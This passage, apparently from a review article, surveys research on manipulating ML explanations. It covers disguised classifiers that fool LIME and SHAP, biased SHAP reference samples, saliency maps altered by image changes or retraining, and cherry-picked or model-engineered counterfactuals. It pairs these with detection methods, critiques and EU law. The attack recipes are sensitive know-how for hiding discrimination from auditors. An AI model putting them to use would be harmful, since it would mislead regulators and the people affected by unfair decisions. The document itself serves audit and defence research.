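| Realistic variations, attacker has the generator | 84.3% | 28.8% | 6.2% |

On German Credit, more than half of the defence's benefit disappeared once the attacker adapted, which is a good reason to distrust defences tested only against old attacks. The result on Communities and Crime looks poor partly because ranking the protected feature first is a demanding standard in a dataset with 100 features. Against the adapted attacker, the protected feature was among the top ten in 83% of cases, compared with 9% for ordinary LIME, so an auditor who read the top ten scores would usually have seen it.

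Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also gave attackers the same generators as the defenders. They tested three generators in LIME and SHAP, and two of them in IME, a slower tool that estimates Shapley values without fitting a linear model. Two of the three made LIME considerably harder to mislead on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. The researchers suspect that the generators failed to reproduce strict relationships, such as racial shares adding up to 100%, and that the attackers' classifiers detected this.

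SHAP remained easier to mislead than LIME, perhaps because it still mixes real and generated values in the same record. IME was fairly hard to mislead even without a new generator.

An attacker can also adapt by using the innocent rule only on inputs that are almost certainly artificial. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested this on COMPAS at several levels of caution. The improved tools still ranked race first often enough to alert a regulator, since, as the researchers point out, a few such cases would be enough.

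Realistic sampling has drawbacks, though. It changed LIME's scores considerably even when the classifier wasn't built to deceive, though it hardly changed SHAP's and IME's. The auditor also needs real records to train a generator, so Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to guarantee access to the training data of sensitive models.

Realistic sampling has a more serious drawback when another feature closely tracks race, as in Lakkaraju and Bastani's two-feature example. In that example, only unrealistic cases can show which of the two features the classifier uses, and a realistic sampler avoids those cases.

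### Detecting the change of rule

Carmichael and Scheirer keep the unrealistic variations and use them to catch the company. Their method assumes that a classifier which isn't cheating will usually give similar cases similar outputs. The auditor collects real cases and the classifier's outputs for them, then finds the 15 real cases nearest to each of the tool's variations. The variation gets a score of

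d_other / (d_other + d_same)

where d_same is its distance from neighbours with the same output and d_other is its distance from neighbours with a different one. If a variation labelled "not risky" is at distance 3 from "not risky" neighbours and at distance 1 from "risky" ones, it scores 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25. A low score means that the output is surprising for a case of that kind.

The auditor scores some real cases in the same way. The test statistic is roughly the average score for real cases minus the average for variations, so a large gap suggests that the classifier follows a different rule when the tool queries it. Carmichael and Scheirer tested five disguised and three undisguised classifiers with each tool.

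| | Gap for undisguised classifiers | Gap for disguised classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

They report catching every attack without a false alarm, using any threshold from 0.11 to 0.12 for LIME and from 0.00 to 0.12 for SHAP. The SHAP result is convincing for these datasets, but the LIME result is fragile because its range of workable thresholds is only 0.01 wide, about as much as the gap typically varied between repeated runs. An auditor with a new dataset wouldn't know where to set the threshold. The undisguised classifiers also followed very simple rules, and a more complicated undisguised model might give more surprising outputs on strange inputs.

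An auditor can also use the same scores to repair an explanation, by discarding variations with surprising outputs, generating replacements, and running LIME or SHAP on the resulting set. On COMPAS, this made race the top-ranked feature again. It was less successful with LIME on Communities and Crime, where the protected feature did not return to first place for one disguised classifier, although the detector still flagged that classifier.

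Carmichael and Scheirer didn't test a company that knew about their method and tried to pass it. They also left out companies that cheat only occasionally, which they acknowledge are harder to detect. They do consider a company that notices a run of similar queries and applies the innocent rule to all of them. Their answer is to shuffle the queries so that variations of different cases arrive mixed together. They also advise auditors to limit how fast they send queries, to avoid suspicion.

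### Combining LIME and SHAP

A classifier built to fool LIME often fails to fool SHAP, so an auditor might use both. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* describes a similar defence for image explanations, in which averaging the results of several methods resists an attack aimed at one of them. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated Slack and colleagues' COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results, then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score.

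They varied how well the attacker's classifier could recognise artificial inputs, measured by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. LIME alone held up well until the F1 score reached about 0.75 or 0.8, then failed abruptly. SHAP started to fail at about 0.5 but declined slowly. The combined score kept an accuracy above 0.8 until the F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually.

That may not be enough, since on a similar measure Carmichael and Scheirer's attackers scored 0.99 at recognising LIME's variations of COMPAS records and 0.82 at recognising SHAP's. Multiplication is also a questionable way to combine the tools. If an attacker reduces LIME's score for race to zero, the product is zero regardless of SHAP's score. Two negative scores also multiply to a positive one, so the combined score no longer shows which way a feature pushed the decision.

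Chauhan and colleagues used attacks built for LIME or for SHAP, but none built for the two combined. They acknowledge that this prevents a fair comparison with either tool alone.

### Choosing the reference data

A company that supplies the reference data can manipulate SHAP's explanations without disguising its model. Making the variations of the input more realistic wouldn't prevent this, because the reference data describes real people.

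*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical auditor who has the model's output for everyone and knows that the model favours one group. The company being audited replies that the gap comes from legitimate features, not race itself. To check, the auditor uses SHAP to divide the gap among the features. For privacy reasons, the company provides full records for only a sample of each group.

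SHAP compares each person in the disadvantaged group with reference people from the other group, and race may matter more in some comparisons than in others. Suppose race accounts for 0.30 of the difference in output when the reference person comes from one half of the favoured group, and 0.05 when the person comes from the other half. A random sample would give race a score of about 0.175. A sample drawn four-fifths from the second half would give 0.10. If the outputs in that sample still resemble those of the whole group, the total gap hardly changes, so SHAP attributes the missing 0.075 to other features. This supports the company's defence that those features explain the gap.

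Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks on four datasets with samples of 200 people. The median attack cut the protected feature's score by about 90% on COMPAS and on a bank marketing dataset, and by about 50% on Adult Income and on Communities and Crime. In one Adult Income example, gender went from having the strongest negative score to ranking sixth.

The auditor ran statistical tests comparing the model's outputs for the sample with those for the whole group, and consistently failed to detect the fraud. This was partly because the company had tried its samples on the same tests and rejected any sampling method that was detected too often. The auditor could compare only outputs because the company had kept the records of everyone outside the sample private.

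The attack works only on models where the effect of race varies from person to person. It wouldn't work for Slack and colleagues' COMPAS classifier, which uses only race, because every comparison between a Black defendant and a white one would give race the same score. The auditor could also block the attack easily in this scenario. They already have an output for everyone, so they could choose 200 entries at random and ask the company for those records.

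Changing how the data represents a feature can have a similar effect. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept an income model fixed and changed only how they recorded age before running SHAP. For one person, age was the most important feature when recorded exactly, with a score of 0.99. When they grouped ages into 12 equal ranges, its score fell to 0.37 and it ranked fifth. The scores still added up to the same decision, so checking their total would not have revealed the change.

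Merging racial categories had an even larger effect. Putting white and Black people, or white and Asian people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. Hwang and colleagues also searched for the age ranges that would best hide the importance of age, and these generally worked better than equal ranges. Analysts often group ages and merge small categories for ordinary reasons, so it is hard to prove that a company did so to hide something. An auditor would need the original records to rerun SHAP on exact ages and separate racial categories.

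## Image and text highlights altered to show a chosen reason

LIME and SHAP work out which features matter by sending a model many variations of a case. A tool with access to a neural network's internals can use the network's gradient instead. For each input, the gradient measures how fast the output would change if that input changed very slightly. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the score for "dog" by 0.02, that pixel's gradient is 2. Colouring the pixels with the largest gradients produces a highlight, also called a saliency map. The same method can highlight words in a text.

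Plain gradients give noisy, cluttered pictures, according to *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), so researchers have developed variants. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. Grad-CAM combines gradients with the activity of a late layer to highlight a coarse patch of the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the units of each earlier layer in turn, until it reaches the pixels.

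If a network labels a photo "dog" and the highlight covers the dog, a viewer will probably conclude that the network recognised the animal and didn't rely on the grass behind it. The highlight supports that conclusion only if it would have fallen elsewhere had the network relied on the grass. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, cite earlier tests in which some popular highlighting methods produced much the same highlights after researchers had randomised the network's parameters or its training labels. Such a method could highlight the dog even if the network had learned nothing about dogs.

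### Changing the image

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, left the network alone and made changes to the image that are hard to see. They searched for an altered image x′ with a low value of

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here h(x′) is the altered image's highlight, t is the highlight the manipulator wants, and g gives the network's outputs. The first term pushes h(x′) toward t, and the second keeps the outputs close to those for the original image x. γ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

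They tested six highlighting methods on VGG-16, a network that classifies photos, using 100 ImageNet images for each method. They altered each image so that its highlight would match that of a second photo chosen at random. In one case, a photo of a dog was given the highlight of a cat. The network's classification stayed the same for every image, and its class probabilities typically changed by about 0.001. Results were comparable on three other networks.

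Dombrowski and colleagues used arbitrary target highlights to show how much control they had. A cat-shaped highlight on a photo of a dog would make most viewers suspicious, so someone who wanted to deceive them would choose a highlight on the object they expect. That person would need detailed knowledge of the network and control over the images, which a company demonstrating its own product is more likely to have than an outsider.

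### Why the highlight moves when the output doesn't

A gradient describes only what happens in the immediate neighbourhood of an input. In a made-up model with two inputs, let the output be

x₁ + 0.001 sin(1000x₂)

The second input changes the output by at most 0.001 in either direction, but its gradient, cos(1000x₂), ranges from −1 to 1. The table keeps x₁ at 0.5.

| x₂ | Output | Gradient for x₁ | Gradient for x₂ |
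|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.00157 | 0.501 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.00314 | 0.500 | 1 | −1 |

A tiny change in x₂ reverses its score and leaves the output where it started.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe this geometrically. All the images that get the same output form a surface, and the gradient at any point is at right angles to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot. They prove that if the network is smooth and the highlight is the gradient scaled to length 1, the highlight can change by at most λd, where λ is the surface's greatest curvature near the image and d is the length of the shortest path along the surface from the original image to the altered one. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The surfaces of these networks consist of flat pieces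 that meet at kinks, where the curvature is unlimited.

The proposed defence is to compute the highlight with each ReLU's kink replaced by a smooth curve, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), where z is the unit's input. The greatest possible curvature is proportional to β, so halving β halves the limit on how far the highlight can move. An older method, SmoothGrad, has a similar effect by averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. In the made-up model, averaging over a range of x₂ values gives x₂ a score near zero, which better reflects how little it matters.

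Both smoothing methods recovered the original highlights from manipulated images. The smoothed highlights were also harder to manipulate than ordinary ones when Dombrowski and colleagues attacked them directly. But for most highlighting methods, the search for a manipulated image ran for only about a third as many steps against the β-smoothed version as against the ordinary one. Unless the shorter searches had already stopped improving, the comparison is biased in favour of the defence.

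Smoothing also makes the highlight less faithful, because it describes a smoothed copy of the network, while the real network still makes its decisions with ReLU units. The copy closely matches the real network only when β is large, which is when smoothing gives the least protection.

### Changing the model

A developer can retrain a network to produce misleading highlights without altering the images. Heo and colleagues further trained three already trained image classifiers, adding to the usual penalty for wrong answers a second penalty that grew as the highlight moved away from the one they wanted. The table shows how often this worked when they targeted Grad-CAM, judged by success thresholds they chose themselves. The first three rows of results come from 10,000 ordinary images, and the next two from 200 composites of elephants and fire trucks.

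| | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight moved to the edge of the image | 89% | 97% | 82% |
| Brightest parts of the highlight dimmed | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| Centre of the highlight shifted | 81% | 67% | 73% |
| Elephant explained by the fire truck | 1% | 76% | 4% |
| Fire truck explained by the elephant | 70% | 88% | 0% |
| Accuracy before retraining | 72.4% | 76.1% | 74.4% |
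| Lowest accuracy after retraining | 70.6% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

Making a highlight useless was much easier than making it point to a chosen wrong object. But a developer with something to hide needs a highlight that looks right, because a useless one might puzzle a regulator. Heo and colleagues give one example, a network trained on census records to predict income. The original explanation gave high scores to race and sex. After retraining, the explanation no longer did, and the network's accuracy was essentially the same.

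Retraining can work because accuracy depends only on the network's outputs for realistic inputs, while the gradient also depends on its outputs for nearby unrealistic ones. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves a general version of this. In the two-feature example from earlier sections, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so the formulas x₁, x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ give the same output for every real case, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2). A developer can therefore choose the formula whose gradient looks best without changing any decision on real cases.

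Heo and colleagues argue that a regulator couldn't detect the hidden bias without the original model or its training data, but their own results suggest a test that needs neither. They disturbed parts of each image in the order given by a highlight and measured how quickly the network lost confidence in its answer. For the retrained DenseNet121 they tested, the original highlight still identified the parts that mattered, so the network's reasoning had hardly changed. The altered highlight identified those parts less well than choosing pixels at random. A regulator could compare a highlight with random pixels using only the submitted network and its highlight, although a network designed to recognise disturbed images might evade the test.

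### Hiding a feature from six methods at once

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, applied the idea to records about people. They retrained networks to minimise

L + (α/n) Σ |∂L/∂xᵢⱼ|

L is the ordinary training error, n is the number of people, and xᵢⱼ is person i's value for the feature j that the developer wants to hide. The second term penalises the network if a slight change in that feature would change its error, and α sets the size of the penalty.

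Before retraining, gender was among the five most important features for about 2,000 to 4,500 people in the Adult Income training set, depending on the explanation method. After retraining, it was in the top five for fewer than 30 people under any of the six methods, which included LIME and SHAP. The next table shows how retraining affected the networks' predictions for people outside the training data.

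| Data | Feature hidden | Fall in accuracy | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Age, gender or race | 2.7 to 3.1 points | 10% to 11% |
| Bank marketing | Age or marital status | 2.2 to 2.3 points | 7% to 8% |
| COMPAS | Age, race or sex | 2.7 to 3.2 points | 18% to 19% |
| German Credit | Age or gender | 4.2 to 5.8 points | 16% to 18% |

When Dimanov and colleagues hid race in COMPAS, more than 180 of every 1,000 defendants got a different label. They call the number of changed predictions small, which is hard to accept here. Judging by the accuracy figures, about 105 correct labels became wrong and about 78 wrong ones became correct, so most of the changes cancelled out in the average. A company's customers might notice such a change even if the accuracy score barely moved.

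It is less clear whether the retrained networks still relied on the hidden feature. They could have, because a feature can affect the output even where its gradient is zero. Suppose gender is coded as 0 or 1 and the output jumps at 0.5. The gradient is zero at both values, but switching a person's gender changes the output. Dimanov and colleagues found that their retrained networks were more accurate than networks trained with the feature held constant, which suggests that the feature still contributed something. But LIME, which changes the feature's value instead of using the gradient, also ranked gender low, so some of the fall in importance may have been real. Retraining made the networks less fair for some features and fairer for others, with no consistent pattern.

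A developer can also arrange for highlights to change on selected inputs only, so normal-looking examples don't show that the rest are honest.

### Whether people notice

These three experiments measured changes in the explanations. Dombrowski and colleagues compared the pictures using similarity formulas and by eye, while the other two teams counted altered highlights or rankings. None of the teams asked viewers whether the explanation looked suspicious or made them trust the model more.

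Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2022), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, did test people, but with a different kind of deception. Participants read film reviews that a network had classified as positive or negative. Grad-CAM, an explanation method, was used to highlight the words that supported the classification. Sometimes the researchers reported the opposite of the network's answer and highlighted the words that supported the false one. For example, if they reported a negative review as positive, they might highlight its few positive words.

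The researchers recruited 200 people online and removed those who answered too quickly or always gave the same answer. The remaining 140 each judged 25 reviews, rating from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the classification was correct. Their average rating was 3.74 for true reports and 3.58 for false ones. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but tiny for a task in which people could read the review themselves.

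Schneider and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations can fool people. Their experiment can't show how much the highlights contributed, because nobody saw a false classification without them. Participants may just have been careless or inclined to agree with a computer. The highlights also accurately showed which words favoured the reported answer, so the deception was in the answer. The experiment didn't test whether people would notice a highlight that hides the reason for a true answer, though Li and Yin's participants generally rated altered feature scores much like ordinary ones.

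### Software that looks for altered highlights

Schneider and colleagues used altered highlights to test automated detectors. They either removed certain words from the highlights or multiplied each word's score by a random factor. When the alterations were very slight, the detectors trained on examples labelled as honest or deceptive were rarely right more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy passed 90% once the alterations were large enough.

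An auditor usually has no labelled examples of a company's deception, so the researchers trained 35 networks to imitate the company's reported decisions and checked whether the company's highlights differed unusually from those of the imitations. This method reliably caught omitted words even when they made up a small part of the highlights. It reliably caught random distortion only when the distortion could change a score by up to 80%.

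The difficulty is that honest networks disagree too. If a word's true score is a, the average among the imitations is m, and the distortion changes scores by up to a share k, the expected squared difference between the reported score and the average is

(a − m)² + a²k²/3

With a = 1 and m = 0.5, honest disagreement contributes 0.25. An 80% distortion adds 0.21, which is noticeable, while a 20% distortion adds only 0.01. Detection was also easier when the imitations shared a design and differed only in their training data. An auditor who doesn't know how the company built its network will therefore find distortion harder to detect.

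Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so removing one important word is easier to detect than removing two words that are each half as important. A company that relies on one obvious word for gender would therefore be easier to catch than one that relies on dozens of weak clues.

An auditor who can query the model can run a much simpler test by changing only a word that the highlight left out. If the decision changes, the word mattered and the highlight was wrong. Schneider and colleagues recommend that the law give auditors access to the model itself.

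### Newer highlighting methods

More recent research reports that highlights can still be manipulated. *eXIAA* (2025) attacked plain gradients, integrated gradients and a variant of SHAP for neural networks. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports steering the highlights of CLIP, which matches images with text, towards chosen targets without changing its predictions. The attack required only partial knowledge of the model and worked across several model designs and explanation methods.

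Some methods resist these attacks better than others. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) reports attacks on 100 pairs of ImageNet photos, in which the paper's own method, SRD, preserved its highlights best among methods that score individual pixels. The attacks used the same step size against every method, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues chose different step sizes for different methods. An attacker who tuned the search for SRD might alter its highlights more.

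The mathematical remedy in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) is to require that a small change in the input cause only a proportionately small change in the explanation. SmoothGrad approximates this and also gave some protection against retraining. Heo and colleagues lost about 10 points of top-five accuracy (how often the right answer is among the network's top five) before SmoothGrad's highlights looked convincingly altered, compared with under 2 points for the other methods. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand deliberately disturbed inputs, helped less. It can make highlights clearer, but Heo and colleagues still moved the highlights of a network trained this way.

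*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that existing ways of stabilising highlights don't guarantee that the model uses the right features. It proposes training the model both to resist attacks and to produce explanations that match a chosen standard, such as regions that people have marked as relevant. The aim is for the model to use those regions, but penalising highlights that don't match may change only the highlights. Heo and colleagues used a very similar penalty to move highlights to the edges of images. They didn't report checking what those networks relied on, but another network, which they had retrained to dim the brightest parts of its highlights, still relied on much the same parts of the image as before. Developers who train a model to produce sensible highlights therefore need to alter the highlighted regions and check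 that the model's answers change.

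## Choosing the most convenient of many true explanations

The manipulations described so far mostly involved altering a model, an explanation or the data behind it. A company that gives counterfactual explanations, such as "a higher income would have got you the loan", doesn't need to alter any of these. One decision usually has many true counterfactual explanations, and the company can pick the one that suits it.

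In a made-up example, a lender's model gives 3 points per 1,000 euros of income, subtracts 4 points per 1,000 euros of debt, and adds 12 points for certain postcodes. It approves anyone with at least 62 points. An applicant who earns 30,000 euros, owes 10,000 and lives outside those postcodes scores 90 − 40 = 50, so she is 12 points short. She would have got the loan with 4,000 euros more income, 3,000 euros less debt, or an address in one of those postcodes. An extra 2,000 euros of income combined with 1,500 euros less debt would also have been enough, as would many other combinations.

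The lender tells the applicant only that she would have got the loan if she earned 4,000 euros more. This is true, and anyone who reruns the model with an income of 34,000 euros will see it approve the loan. She may use the advice to get a loan next year. But she doesn't learn that someone with the same income and debt in another postcode would have got the loan this year. If postcode correlates with race in her city, the lender has withheld the fact she would most need to contest the refusal.

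Real models give a company far more explanations to choose from. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in the German Credit data, which has 20 features. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) shows that ten tools gave widely varying explanations for a single applicant in an Australian credit dataset. Each tool looks for a small change, but one may count the features that change while another measures distance, which requires deciding how many euros of income are equivalent to a year of age. Most tools also search only some of the possibilities, so a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) can produce a different explanation.

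### When choosing becomes cherry-picking

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give a formal definition. Let F be the set of models the company considered and M the set of explanation methods, with each random seed counting as a separate method. For a person x, the candidate explanations are

E(x) = {m_f(x) : f in F, m in M}

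where m_f(x) is the explanation that method m produces for model f. A utility function u scores the candidates, and a fixed tie-breaking rule turns the scores into a strict ranking. The company has cherry-picked an explanation e if

rank(e) > 1

Under the company's own rule, another explanation ranked higher than the one it gave. In one of the paper's examples, a lender says it prefers explanations with few changes, but it tells a woman that she needed up to 10,000 euros more income and two more years of work, when being male would have been enough.

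The definition concerns whether the company followed its rule, not whether the explanation misleads anyone. In the made-up loan example, the income, debt and postcode explanations each change one feature, so a rule that prefers fewer changes ranks them equally. If the lender always breaks ties in the order income, debt, postcode, it will never mention postcode to this applicant, and under the definition it will never have cherry-picked. Hinns and colleagues say that frequent ties cast doubt on whether a rule is sound, but their definition assumes that the rule is sound.

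A company can also choose its rule after seeing the candidates. Hinns and colleagues illustrate this with a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and an income of 25,000 euros. The model refuses her a loan, but would have approved her with any of these sets of changes:

| Changes | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Male, income 28,000 | 2 | 1.044 |
| Permanent job, income 30,000, age 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
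| Permanent job, income 26,000, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| Male, income 35,000, age 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| Male, permanent job, income 30,000, age 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

A lender that prefers few changes should report the first row. If it doesn't want to mention gender, it can report the third row and claim it has always preferred the shortest distance. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment omittance. The concealment is hard to challenge because distance is a standard criterion.

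The third row's lead also depends on how income is scaled. A change of gender or job type counts as a distance of 1, and differences in income are divided by 10,000 euros, the income range in this example. Dividing by 15,000 instead would return the lead to the first row, so a lender could get the result it wants by changing the scale.

### What an auditor can detect

An auditor has the best chance of catching a company that picks convenient explanations when it has full access, meaning the company shares its code and states its models, methods, seeds and ranking rule. Hinns and colleagues tested this on a random forest trained on the Adult Income data. They ran DiCE, a common counterfactual tool, with ten seeds to get ten candidates per person. The imagined company secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When it claimed to report the nearest candidate,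 checking ten people was enough to catch it, because some of the reported explanations weren't the nearest.

When the company instead claimed to report the candidate with the fewest changes, an audit of the same ten people found no cheating. Eight of the first 100 people had a candidate with fewer changes than the one reported. If 8% is typical, a random audit of ten people would miss the cheating about 43% of the time, and an audit of 50 would miss it less than 2% of the time.

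Even an auditor with full access can't see which explanations the company tried and left out. Suppose an explanation tool lists postcode as a factor in 30% of its runs for an applicant. A lender that tries three seeds has a 97% chance of getting at least one explanation without postcode, and it can then declare the seed that produced it. When the auditor reruns the tool with that seed, the result will match the reported explanation exactly.

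An auditor with partial access, for example without the seeds or the model, has to judge whether the explanations look like an honest company's. Hinns and colleagues compared DiCE runs that could change any feature with runs that couldn't change sensitive ones. They used 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search, and averaged each run over the same 500 people. In 25 of 100 matched pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, even though restricting the search should make simple explanations harder to find. The version of DiCE they used copies values from other people's records, changing more and more features until the output flips, so it can easily miss a simpler explanation, and a restriction sometimes steers it towards one.

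Changing the seeds often changed the explanations' quality scores more than the restriction did, and switching to another version of DiCE changed them even more. Hinns and colleagues conclude that such scores can't reliably expose cherry-picking. That seems right for this dataset and tool, but the scores don't measure which features an explanation mentions, and an auditor could count how often each feature appears. If honest runs mentioned sex in only 2% of cases, the chance of seeing 500 explanations without it would be about 1 in 24,000. The count would show that the company filters its explanations, but not why. The company could reply that it leaves out features applicants can't change, which is common practice and often sensible.

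Applicants or journalists who pool the explanations they have received have the least information. Hinns and colleagues prove that, with no limits on the possible models, methods and rules, nobody can tell whether a reported explanation is cherry-picked. Knowing the type of model helps a little. Suppose a lender claims to use a weighted sum of features but tells women that they needed to earn more and men that they needed to earn less. In a weighted sum, extra income moves everyone's score in the same direction, so the lender must have misdescribed how it produced the explanations.

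### Building the choice into the model

If a company only selects among explanations, an auditor with access to the model can use a counterfactual tool to look for the ones the company left out. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed that a company can also train the model so that the tool gives different advice for different groups.

Many tools start from a person's details, x, and make small changes that reduce

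λ(f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's probability of the favourable output for the altered details x′, d measures the size of the changes, and λ balances the two. The search stops when no small adjustment to x′ reduces the total, even if another counterfactual would require much smaller changes. Slack and colleagues trained neural networks so that searches starting from people's real details stop at counterfactuals that require large changes. If the company first adds a small fixed change, δ, to the details of people in the favoured group, the search finds counterfactuals that require smaller changes. In the paper's illustration, δ changes a man's age by half a year.

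The table shows the average cost of the advice for networks trained on the Communities and Crime data, where the favourable output is a prediction of low violent crime. The "Wachter" method comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017).

| Search method | Majority-Black communities | Other communities | Other communities, with δ |
|---|---|---|---|
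| Wachter | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 |
| Wachter, favouring fewer changes | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 |
| Guided by typical cases | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 |

An auditor who ran the tool on both groups would see advice requiring nearly the same amount of change from each, except perhaps with DiCE, where the amounts differ by 16%. The company could still give the favoured communities advice that requires between 2.3 and 20 times less change. On German Credit, where men were the favoured group, the advice required about half as much change. The networks' accuracy stayed within about three points of an ordinary network's on both datasets.

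The advice given to the disfavoured group is true, because the model would give a favourable output to anyone who followed it, but it requires larger changes than necessary. An auditor who knows this can start the search from a different point. When Slack and colleagues added random noise to the starting point, the advantage under the Wachter method fell from about 20 times to 1.2 times, and the manipulated network's accuracy fell to 75%. Smaller networks were also harder to manipulate but less accurate.

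### When the provider's interests oppose the recipient's

Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can't serve their legal purpose when the company and the recipient have opposing interests. They distinguish this adversarial setting from a cooperative one, such as engineers debugging their own model or a company working with doctors on a tool for diagnosing skin cancer. A bank that refuses a loan to someone who suspects discrimination is in an adversarial setting.

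Their argument starts from the purpose of explanations, which lawmakers hope will let people trust a decision, contest it or do better next time. All three depend on the explanation being correct, but a complicated model has no single correct explanation. The company chooses the explanation tool and its settings, the model, and often the reference data, and each choice can change the explanation. Since many options are reasonable, an outsider has no principled way to object to the ones that suit the company.

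The company can also change which explanations are available by choosing a different model. For a typical person in the German Credit data, fewer than half the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another of similar accuracy. On a breast cancer dataset, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one feature, while a random forest had none. A lender whose model produced embarrassing explanations that cited only postcode might therefore be able to switch to a model that produced none, without losing much accuracy.

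Bordt and colleagues also argue that giving an examiner the power to check explanations makes the explanations redundant. To check one, the examiner has to send inputs to the model. An examiner who can do that should ignore the company's explanations and test the model for discrimination directly.

This is good advice for examiners, but an applicant usually can't query the model. Bordt and colleagues call explanations of single decisions "either trivial or harmful" in adversarial settings. That seems too strong when an applicant wants to know how to get a loan. The lender wants customers who can repay, so telling the applicant about the 4,000 euros may serve them both. But their interests conflict over whether the refusal was fair.

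Specific questions about a model can still have correct answers even when there is no single correct explanation. For example, a lender can find out with one query whether a different postcode would have got an applicant the loan. Much of the lender's freedom in explaining the decision comes from choosing which question to answer.

### Why someone has to choose

No applicant would read 100 explanations. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues that explanations produce understanding only if they are relevant and comprehensible to their audience, so explainers have to leave some things out. An applicant who only wants a loan and can't move house has little use for advice about postcodes.

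Wachter and colleagues suggest that several diverse explanations may help people more than the one that requires the smallest change. In the loan example, the lender could give one explanation each for income, debt and postcode. But a lender that controls the list could fill it with different combinations of income and debt and leave out postcode.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, accept that both kinds of explanation require subjective choices, because features in a model don't correspond neatly to actions in the world. For example, to earn 4,000 euros more, an applicant may have to change jobs, which could lower their score if the model also counts years with the same employer. They warn that such choices give decision makers unchecked power. Selecting among explanations is useful, so someone should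 be allowed to do it, but that doesn't have to be the lender.

### Fixing the rule in advance

Because cherry-picking is hard to detect afterwards, Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting companies' choices beforehand. Companies would disclose their full procedure, including random seeds and computing limits, and sectors such as banking would agree on shared standards for methods and ranking rules. A lender required to rank explanations by how few changes they involve couldn't switch to ranking them by distance after seeing that the top one mentioned gender.

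A lender could still choose a bad rule by trying several on past applicants and adopting the one whose explanations mention postcode least often. It would then follow that rule perfectly, so this remedy works only if a regulator or another independent body writes the rule or at least examines what it leaves out.

Publishing the rule also lets the company prepare for it. For their manipulation, Slack and colleagues assume that the company knows which counterfactual method the auditor will use. They think this is realistic because regulators often publish their tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does. Hinns and colleagues suggest declaring a set of seeds in advance. This would stop a company from searching for a convenient seed, but could also let it train a model to produce convenient explanations with the declared ones. A regulator could instead publish the rule but draw the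 seeds and starting points only after the company has submitted its model.

A standard could also separate advice from disclosure. The lender would choose the most practical advice, but would always have to state whether changing a protected feature, or a likely stand-in such as postcode, would have reversed the decision by itself. This rule would have exposed the role of postcode in the loan example, but it would miss a feature that matters without being decisive. If the favoured postcodes were worth 8 points instead of 12, the applicant would have needed both a favoured postcode and about 1,300 euros more income. The lender could then truthfully say that changing her postcode alone would not have reversed the decision, even though postcode would account for two-thirds of the points she was missing.

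### What EU law requires

Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contained no general right to an explanation, and that the Court of Justice would have to settle what the law did require. In February 2025, the Court addressed part of that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). In that case, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

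According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. It "could" be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual explanation does.

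Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the trade body for financial service providers that a general description probably wouldn't be enough and that the explanation must concern the individual's own case. It also quoted the Court's view that a detailed description of every step isn't clear enough. Companies must therefore choose what to tell people.

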